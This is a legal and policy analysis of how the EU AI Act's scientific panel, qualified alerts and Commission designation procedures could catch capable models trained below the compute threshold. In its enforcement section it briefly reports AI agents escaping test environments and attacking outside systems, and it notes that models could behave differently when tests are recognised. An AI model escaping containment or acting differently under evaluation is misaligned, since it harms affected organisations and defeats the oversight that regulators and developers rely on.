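The panel needs a simple majority of all its members to adopt an alert, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure could soften this by including a silence procedure, which the regulation allows, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. Because the panel's 60 members have other jobs, such a procedure could matter more than the exact majority required.

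The European Commission's original draft required a qualified majority, which is a higher bar than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this was unnecessarily high because an alert does not automatically lead to designation. The final version requires a simple majority, as the institute asked. The Commission justifies requiring a majority at all by the possible consequences for the provider, which is reasonable because an alert can lead to a formal investigation. But 31 votes is still a demanding requirement for a specialised risk. For example, three experts on biological weapons would have to persuade 28 colleagues, most of whom work on something else.

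### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. Before it uses them, it must inform the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. If it decides against using them, it closes the alert.

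The two-week deadline for deciding whether to investigate is flexible, because the AI Office can ask for additional information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. There is no deadline for the investigation itself or for a designation.

The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel. The same duty would be even more useful for alerts, because the panel would learn whether its evidence was too weak or the office had other priorities.

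The list of measures that the AI Office must consider does not include designation. In the pathogen example, the alert might already contain everything the Commission needs, because anyone can test an open-weight model. The AI Office would then have no reason to request information or evaluate the model again, and the regulation would require it to close the alert. The Commission could still designate the model based on the panel's evidence, so closing an alert does not always mean rejecting it.

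If the AI Office investigates, the panel remains involved. The secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run together, consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

### Getting information from providers

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so. According to Recital 163, this mechanism is meant to give the panel the information it needs for tasks such as alerts.

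To request information, the rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel's members and must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the protection of trade secrets. Even if it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision but does not have to.

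Panel members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may need the AI Office's cooperation twice, once to have a rapporteur appointed and once to get information. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request the information, and the regulation does not guarantee that these members will get one. The AI Office would have little reason to refuse an appointment if a third of the panel wanted it, but the rules would be clearer if the members could choose the rapporteur themselves.

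If the company provides the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see it, for a limited time. They must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it secure. The other 57 or so members would have to vote on the alert without seeing the information, relying on the rapporteur's account. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to reach when the case depends on confidential data.

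The panel can avoid all of this by using public evidence. It only needs a reason to suspect a risk, and published tests of an open-weight model may be enough. For a closed model, members can run tests through the API, but they may not be able to learn what it was trained on or how it behaves without its safeguards.

### The members and their independence

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the 60 experts on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair, both nominated by the members, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Most members work at universities.

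Nationality rules limited the Commission's choice. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. None of these countries may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if it has a suitable candidate. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that every small country had an expert on advanced AI. Zenner wanted members who had tested general-purpose models independently of the companies that make them, and warned against another group of generalists.

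The published list partly addresses this concern. It includes 49 nationals of those countries, one more than the minimum, with at least one from every member state. Several members specialise in testing models, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the benchmark proposal for the JRC. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, which would be useful for an alert about a biological model.

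Under Article 68 of the AI Act, panel members must be impartial, take no instructions from anyone in their work for the panel, and publish a declaration of interests. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or has a contract with one. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution, as well as current investments. A past job at an AI company does not exclude them.

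The ban on contracts could have excluded the evaluators Zenner had in mind, because organisations that test models before release often work under agreements with the developers. The implementing regulation is more flexible than the call because it refers to relationships that "could affect" an expert's independence. It also applies to the expert personally, so a contract held by the expert's employer is not automatically a problem. A member whose employer has such a contract should still stay out of alerts about the client's model or a close competitor's. The secretariat is responsible for managing these conflicts.

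The rules do less to protect the panel's independence from the Commission, which appoints the members and decides whether to renew their terms. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the new Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently to the AI Office. The same name is on the panel's list. If he holds both positions, he votes on whether to send alerts to an office he advises. The rules do not forbid this, and it may help the two bodies work together, but it makes the panel a less detached critic of the AI Office.

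Members may not disclose confidential information they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. If the AI Office closed an alert that relied on a company's confidential documents, the members who supported the alert could therefore not publish that evidence. They could still publish their own research from public sources.

### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models during the year before its investigative powers began. The panel could not issue alerts for most of that year because the Commission did not appoint it until June 2026.

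The panel has since worked mainly on the largest companies. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and how far AI might speed up its own development. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

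On 18 November, the chair presented the panel's work to the national representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). At its second regular meeting on 23 November, the first in person, the panel discussed what to work on in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
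- loss of control.

These areas include the dangers most likely to come from a specialised model below the compute threshold. The public accounts mention no work on finding such models, though members could suggest further topics at the meeting.

There is no public record of a qualified alert as of early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, because the regulation requires the European Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential information, but not its alerts. Journalists could request an alert under the EU's rules on access to documents, although these have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

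The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without naming the model or the provider, with a summary of what the AI Office decided. Removing the names might not hide the model's identity when only one or two models fit the description. But the Commission could at least publish how many alerts it receives each year and how many it closes without investigating. These counts would reveal nothing confidential and would help outsiders judge whether the system works.

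### How useful alerts are below the threshold

An alert is most useful for a model that the AI Office has not noticed. The Commission receives no routine notifications about models below the compute threshold, and the AI Office cannot test every model released in the EU. The 60 experts follow research in their fields and may come across a dangerous result long before a regulator does. Their other jobs are an advantage, because a biologist who tests models at work can discover that one is dangerous without an official assignment.

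The same jobs leave less time for writing the alert. The Commission pays members only when they act as rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested. Members therefore aren't paid for an alert they prepare on their own initiative, even though it may take weeks of testing and much persuasion to win 31 votes. This gives them little incentive to do the one task that the panel is supposed to do without being asked. The Commission could fix this cheaply by paying members for any alert that the panel adopts.

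If the AI Office already suspects that a model poses systemic risk, it does not need an alert. It can ask the panel for advice on classification, which is one of the panel's tasks, and the Commission can then designate the model on its own initiative. The experts would be paid, the AI Office could appoint a rapporteur from the start, and the Commission would normally have to publish the panel's opinion. The two bodies already work together without a formal alert, as they did when the panel contributed to the requests for information.

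The alert procedure is more important when the panel and the AI Office disagree, or when the office is too busy to look at a model. Unlike informal advice, an alert obliges the office to consider the panel's evidence and make a decision. But the panel cannot appeal if the office closes the alert. Nor can it designate a model itself, and the Commission may decline to do so even when the alert is unanimous and the evidence is excellent.

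## How the Commission reaches a designation decision

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model without waiting for an alert, but it sets no stages or deadlines and does not mention a hearing. Most of the procedure comes from the Commission's investigative powers in Chapter IX of the AI Act and from the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bind the Commission whenever it takes a decision against a company.

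| Step | What the AI Act prescribes | What general EU law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a model | Nothing specific | The Commission must examine a case carefully and impartially |
| Gathering evidence | Articles 91 and 92, within their limits | Requests must be proportionate |
| Assessing the model | Equivalence under Article 51(1)(b), using the Annex XIII criteria | The evidence must be accurate and support the conclusion |
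| Hearing the provider | No hearing in Article 52; some procedural rights in Article 94 | The provider must be able to comment before the decision |
| Deciding | The Commission "may" designate | The decision must give reasons and be proportionate |
| Legal effect | The Article 55 duties apply | The decision takes effect when the provider receives it |
| Publication | An up-to-date list of systemic-risk models | Confidential business information stays protected |
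| Challenge | A request for reassessment after six months | An action before the EU courts within about two months |

### Noticing a model

A Commission official said that the AI Office monitors the market and concerns raised by national regulators and citizens (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

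All three are for reporting infringements, so they are poorly suited to designation. The provider of a small but dangerous model may have followed every rule that applies to it, in which case there is no infringement to report. The AI Office can still use what it learns through these channels. The whistleblower tool could be particularly valuable for a closed model, because employees may know of test results that nobody outside the company has seen.

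The AI Office has few people to follow up such leads. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense with so few staff, but it would leave hardly anyone to look for dangerous models below the compute threshold.

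In November, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that it had learned of some incidents at the largest companies from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Those companies have to report serious incidents, unlike the provider of an unclassified model.

### Demanding documents under Article 91

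Suppose a security firm tells the AI Office that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and sold only through an API breaks into computer networks about as well as the most advanced models. The office would first ask the provider for information.

Article 91(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, allows the Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. Neither power is limited to systemic-risk models, so the provider in the example would have to hand over its technical documentation. The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

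The documentation would cover the model's size, training data and compute, but probably not its hacking capabilities, because the Act requires detailed evaluation results only for systemic-risk models. To get the provider's internal test results, the Commission would have to request additional information, which it can do only to assess compliance. The provider could reply that Article 55 does not apply to its model, so there is no compliance with it to assess.

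The Commission has a good argument for requesting a model's test results if the model may match the most advanced ones. A model that does match them is automatically in the systemic-risk class, and its provider must meet the Article 55 duties without any Commission decision. The test results are therefore relevant to whether the provider is complying. But the Commission would need some reason to suspect such capabilities, such as the security firm's findings. It could hardly send the same request to every small provider in the hope of finding something.

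The argument fails for a model that the Commission would designate because of its impact. Such a model joins the class only when the Commission designates it, so its provider can't breach Article 55 before then.

Article 91(3) avoids this problem because it lets the Commission request information for the scientific panel without linking the request to compliance. The AI Office could ask the panel for an opinion on the model's classification, and the panel could then ask the Commission to request the test results. This is slower, because enough panel members have to support the request, but it's harder for a provider to contest.

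### Running tests under Article 92

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two purposes for which it may do so:

- (a) to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- (b) to investigate systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in particular after a qualified alert about a concrete risk.

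Read literally, purpose (b) covers only models already classified as posing systemic risk, although it is the natural purpose for finding out whether a model is dangerous. On that reading, the Commission would have to designate a model before it could run the tests that might justify the designation.

Purpose (a) covers any general-purpose AI model. For the model in the example, the AI Office could argue, as it could for documents, that it has to test the model to find out whether the provider owes the Article 55 duties. It would have to request information first and explain why the answers were not enough. A court might accept this argument, or it might object that the legislators wrote a separate rule for investigating systemic risks and limited it to models with systemic risk.

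A qualified alert strengthens the case that the Commission can evaluate a model before designating it. Article 90(2) lets the Commission respond to an alert by using the powers in that part of the Act "for the purpose of assessing the matter". An alert can concern any general-purpose AI model. If the AI Office could evaluate only models already classed as posing systemic risk, it would lack its best means of assessing an alert about any other model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also describes an alert as allowing the office to evaluate a model directly, without requiring that the model be in that class.

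The broader reading is better because purpose (b) expressly mentions alerts under Article 90(1)(a), the ones that can lead to designation. A provider could still argue that Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers only within their own limits. An alert from the scientific panel may therefore be useful even when the AI Office already suspects a model, because without one the office has no clear power to evaluate an unclassified model for systemic risk.

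### The implementing regulation of July 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers only evaluations under Article 92, for which it sets detailed rules, and proceedings that may lead to a fine. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation does not mention designation or specify whether the AI Office may evaluate an unclassified model, and an implementing act could not have widened Article 92 anyway. A draft of a second implementing regulation, on which the institute commented in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), concerns AI systems rather than models.

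Once Article 92 applies, the regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, who don't have to go through a separate selection procedure.

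In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if it has made a preliminary finding that the provider infringed the Act. The provider of a dangerous model that is not classified as posing systemic risk may not have infringed anything, so the Commission can't rely on this power while it prepares a designation.

All this gives the Commission an incentive to designate early, on thin evidence, and investigate afterwards with the full powers of Article 92(1)(b). That would be risky because EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission took it. Better evidence found later would not validate a designation that was unjustified when made.

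### Evidence the Commission can get without special powers

For an open-weight model, the problem is much smaller. The AI Office can download the weights, count the parameters and run any tests it chooses. It can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and see what the model can do without them. This comes close to a full evaluation under Article 92. The main gap is information about training data and compute, which an open-source provider may be exempt from documenting.

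A closed model is harder to examine. The AI Office can use published benchmark results and run its own tests through the API, but the provider's safeguards or terms of use may block or forbid the tests that matter. As an ordinary customer, the office also can't require the provider to stop logging its queries, so a provider that recognised the tests could change the model's behaviour while they were running.

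In the example, the AI Office would therefore depend heavily on the security firm's results and on whatever the provider discloses. The provider may cooperate voluntarily. Articles 91 and 92 both allow a "structured dialogue" before a formal request, and under Article 92 this can cover internal tests and safeguards. A company that believes its model is harmless has some reason to take part, since the decision would otherwise be based on outsiders' estimates.

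The evidence is likely to be weakest for a closed model with a dangerous ability that few people outside the company know about. However, the provider can block users or withdraw the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

### Hearing the provider

Before the Commission designates a model, it must let the provider comment. This follows from Article 41 of the Charter, which gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. Designation affects the provider adversely because it imposes new duties, with fines for breaching them.

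The AI Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, through Article 94 (listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. Article 94 is among the enforcement rules, so the Commission could argue that it does not cover a classification decision. This would gain the Commission little, because the Charter requires a hearing anyway.

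The implementing regulation has a fuller procedure for fines. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The Commission doesn't have to follow this procedure for designation, but it would be wise to, because a court is unlikely to find a hearing inadequate if it met the standard for fines. The regulation's general rule on deadlines probably does apply directly to designation. Whenever the Commission sets a deadline under the AI Act, it must consider the provider's right to be heard, and it may extend the deadline on a reasoned request.

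The hearing can also produce evidence. If the Commission estimates that a model has 300 billion parameters and relies on an outside firm's tests, the provider can object that the estimate and the test results are wrong. To be convincing, it would usually have to supply the real figures and its own test results, which the Commission may have been unable to demand earlier.

### The decision and its effects

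The decision must give reasons, which should identify the model, describe the tests and the models used for comparison, and explain how the Commission weighed the criteria that counted against designation. The reasons need enough detail for the provider to decide whether to challenge the decision in court, and for the judges to review it. If part of the evidence is confidential, the Commission should at least summarise that part.

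Proportionality is more difficult because designation brings all the duties of Article 55 at once. The Commission cannot impose only the incident-reporting duty on a small company, so it must decide whether the full set of duties is justified for the model. A provider's voluntary promise to test its model is a weak argument against designation, because the Commission could not enforce it. Under Article 93(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding only if its model is already classified as posing systemic risk.

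A decision addressed to a company takes effect when the company receives it. The Article 55 duties apply from then on, and the AI Act provides no preparation period. By contrast, the Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply when it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). A company that has never assessed systemic risks needs time to do so. The Commission could set a later effective date in the decision, or refrain from seeking fines for the first few months. For an older model, the transitional period under Article 111 should also help.

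The provider can bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, within two months and ten days of receiving the decision. The new duties still apply during the case unless the court separately orders a suspension. EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. A designation based on one saturated benchmark would probably fail that check, while several recent tests repeated by independent experts would make it much harder to overturn.

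A provider can request reassessment under Article 52(5) only for reasons that have arisen since the designation decision, so it cannot use the request to correct an error in that decision. The Commission does not have to grant the request. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

### Whether the Commission could be obliged to designate

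Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so it can find that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones and still choose not to designate it. It might do this because the provider already follows the safety chapter of the code of practice, or because other cases are more urgent.

A member state that wanted to force a designation could sue the Commission for failure to act. It would have to prove that the Commission had a duty to designate the model, and the word "may" normally rules out such a duty. The Commission could also end the case by stating its position, for example by refusing with reasons. A company or a private citizen would also have to show that the missing decision concerns them directly and individually.

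The Commission's discretion still has limits. If it designated one company's model and ignored a competitor's equally capable one without good reason, it could be accused of unequal treatment. But the first company would probably just get its designation annulled, which would leave both models outside the class.

The argument that the Commission has a duty to designate a model would be strongest if the scientific panel unanimously considered the model as dangerous as frontier models and the Commission gave no reason for not acting. Even then, a court would be more likely to order the Commission to examine the case properly than to tell it what to decide. In practice, pressure to designate will come from the panel, Parliament and national governments rather than from judges.

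### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen disclosed the requests for information in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. This supports Mätzler's date over Mondaq's later one.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, but did not name the companies or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

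Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a provider into thinking that answering is optional. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so their providers must supply the information.

The requests on safety covered the protections companies had in place, how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. According to ECO, the companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November.

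By then the Commission was also asking about specific incidents. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

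Virkkunen said that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. On 6 November the AI Office therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which models were involved.

Some media, including Euronews in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had already called this an investigation in October. It was one in the ordinary sense, but there is no public record of the Commission opening formal proceedings. In November, Virkkunen was still saying that investigations might follow the requests for information.

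The incidents raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing, which also matters for designation. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is a bold reading, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release. If the courts accept it, the Commission could argue that it may designate an unreleased model after such an escape. Otherwise, it will have to wait until the provider puts the model on the market.

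None of these steps involved classifying a model, nor does the AI Office's next project on testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems and staff, but only for models with systemic risk.

As of 4 December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating any model under the AI Act. The August decision on ChatGPT concerned a service under a different law.

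The European Commission has also not published a list of systemic-risk models, although Article 52(6) requires it to publish one and keep it up to date. The list should include every model in the class, not only those that the Commission designates. Article 52(6) sets no deadline, and its protection of trade secrets could justify leaving out a model that a company has not yet announced. The absence of well-known models above the compute threshold is harder to justify, 16 months after the duty to notify began to apply. A model's status does not depend on the list, but without one, a business that builds on a model has no official place to check whether that model is in the class.

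## Whether designation can catch capable models trained with less compute

The legislators added designation to catch capable models that the compute threshold misses. It can do this only if four things are true:

1. Some models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are as capable as models in the systemic-risk class.
2. The legal test covers them.
3. The Commission can find them while it still matters.
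4. The Commission has the staff and the will to designate them.

The evidence for the first is good, but most of it dates from early 2025. The fourth is the most doubtful.

### Models that did well with less compute

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute with the rule of thumb, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, if its developer publishes both figures. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

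6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, another of the JRC's external studies, and get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is accurate enough for this purpose.

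In the benchmark trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than GPT-4o, the reference model, while Llama 3.1 405B scored lower.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Score in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | Not published | Unknown | 0.993 |
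| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 0.523 |

On these estimates, the compute presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but neither of the two models that beat it. Training Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3.

A second method supports the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. They put the peak speed of the closely related H100 at about 10^15 operations per second, and say large training runs usually last two to four months and achieve 20% to 60% of peak speed. Two months at 30% would give 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at 60%, the total would be only 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

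The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is less certain. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. If both models' estimates were too low by that factor, Qwen2.5-72B would be above the threshold, but DeepSeek-V3 would reach only 4.6 × 10^24.

GPT-4o was also an easy reference to match, and neither model would have qualified against o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, is better evidence because Krakauer's analysis put it level with o1-preview, although a technical fault spoiled its result in the JRC trial. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training (further training after the initial long pass over the data), which brings its total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so a model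 trained with less than half the threshold's compute caught up with a leading model in four months.

### Whether this is still possible in 2026

DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% on GPQA-diamond, which is now far below GPT-6 Astra's 96%. More recent models below the threshold are difficult to identify because developers rarely publish their training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have described its training methods and compute use in detail by 2025.

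A large model can still fall below the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters could train on 33 trillion tokens using just under 10^25 FLOP. If it were a mixture-of-experts model, it could have a trillion parameters in total.

But the most advanced models have probably moved much further above the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold each year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate after Llama 3.1 405B, they would now use more than 10^27 FLOP, over a hundred times the threshold. A model below the threshold would have to match them with less than a hundredth of their compute, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

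A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore probably cannot match the best models of late 2026 in everything. Such a model is much more likely to be able to match some of the weaker models above the threshold, or the best models in a single dangerous area. The first premise holds in this more limited form, which makes the legal test harder to meet.

### Why less compute can be enough

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that first took 4 × 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 FLOP, the threshold, after two years. If it halved every six months, this would take one year. Nobody knows the current rate at the frontier with much confidence, because measuring it would mean repeating very expensive training runs. Erben and colleagues think that compute has grown faster than efficiency, but they stress the uncertainty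 and ask whether regulators could pay for their own experiments.

Better data can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on carefully made synthetic examples raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The extra training took only about 2% of the original compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. However, small models trained this way seem less able to apply their reasoning in other fields, so the method is better suited to producing specialised models than small models with the general abilities of a frontier model.

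In distillation, a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs may be the teacher's finished answers or the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information. Because most of the learning was already done in training the teacher, the student can acquire some of the same abilities with much less compute.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as a correct proof or a working program, and adjusts it to produce more of them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute used in pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. The share was larger for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that it is rising. As developers use more compute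 after pre-training, total training compute will account for more of their models' capabilities, and the threshold will miss fewer capable models.

A model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. A hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take 2,000 times as much. None of this counts as training compute, because it happens after release. Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models may reach advanced capabilities in this way, but consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers.

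The Commission can consider all these effects when it designates a model, since Annex XIII refers to data quality, adaptability, scalability and tools. It should therefore test a model with as much computation as a determined user could afford.

### Which computation counts

Some models that outsiders estimate to be below the threshold may already be above it, because the rule of thumb for estimating compute covers only the training itself. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

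| Counts towards the threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or builds into the model | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| Other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities | Training reward models, and failed experiments that only taught the developers something |

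The rule on synthetic data can make a large difference. Take a model with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens came from a private model with 300 billion active parameters, and that the developer kept one sample in ten. The larger model had to generate 20 trillion tokens:

2 × (300 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

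The total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute presumption applies. If the developer published the synthetic data, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would fall back to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP with no change in the model's capabilities. The Commission allows this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but it gives developers an easy way to stay below the threshold.

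Reinforcement learning creates a similar gap between outside estimates and the compute actually used. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. An outsider who counted only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models in comparable ways.

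Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower rule than the Commission's, leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. This was partly because the compute needed to produce a sample depends on how many others the developer threw away. The Commission's broader rule fits Recital 111 better because, as Erben and colleagues acknowledged, the recital names synthetic data generation as part of total training compute.

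Other critics want more of the compute used in development to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects to an industry proposal to exclude recomputation and discarded branches of development, because developers could then hide substantial parts of their work from regulators. The Commission's guidelines contain similar exclusions. For a model below the threshold, the most important is the exclusion of compute used to train a larger model from which it was distilled. A company could train a very large model for internal use, distil it into a small one, and release only the small one. The compute used to generate the small model's private training data would count, but the compute used to train the large model would not.

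*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. The Commission's annex seems to exclude that compute, because it counts only computation that directly updates the model's own parameters for this purpose. The difference matters because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

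The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error around the provider's estimate. A provider could therefore report 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 10.1 × 10^24. A developer that buys synthetic data from a competitor may struggle to stay within even this margin, because it does not know the size of the competitor's model.

Before the Commission builds a case for designation, it should ask how much computation went into synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If total training compute, including these, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission does not need to prove equivalence.

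### Whether the test covers a model that catches up late

Erben and colleagues expect capabilities that first appear in the largest models to become available with less compute over time. By then, the leading developers usually have more capable models, so gains in efficiency mostly help the developers behind them. The better reading of the Act is that the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the most advanced models. On that reading, a typical model trained with less compute doesn't meet the standard, because the most advanced models have already surpassed its capabilities.

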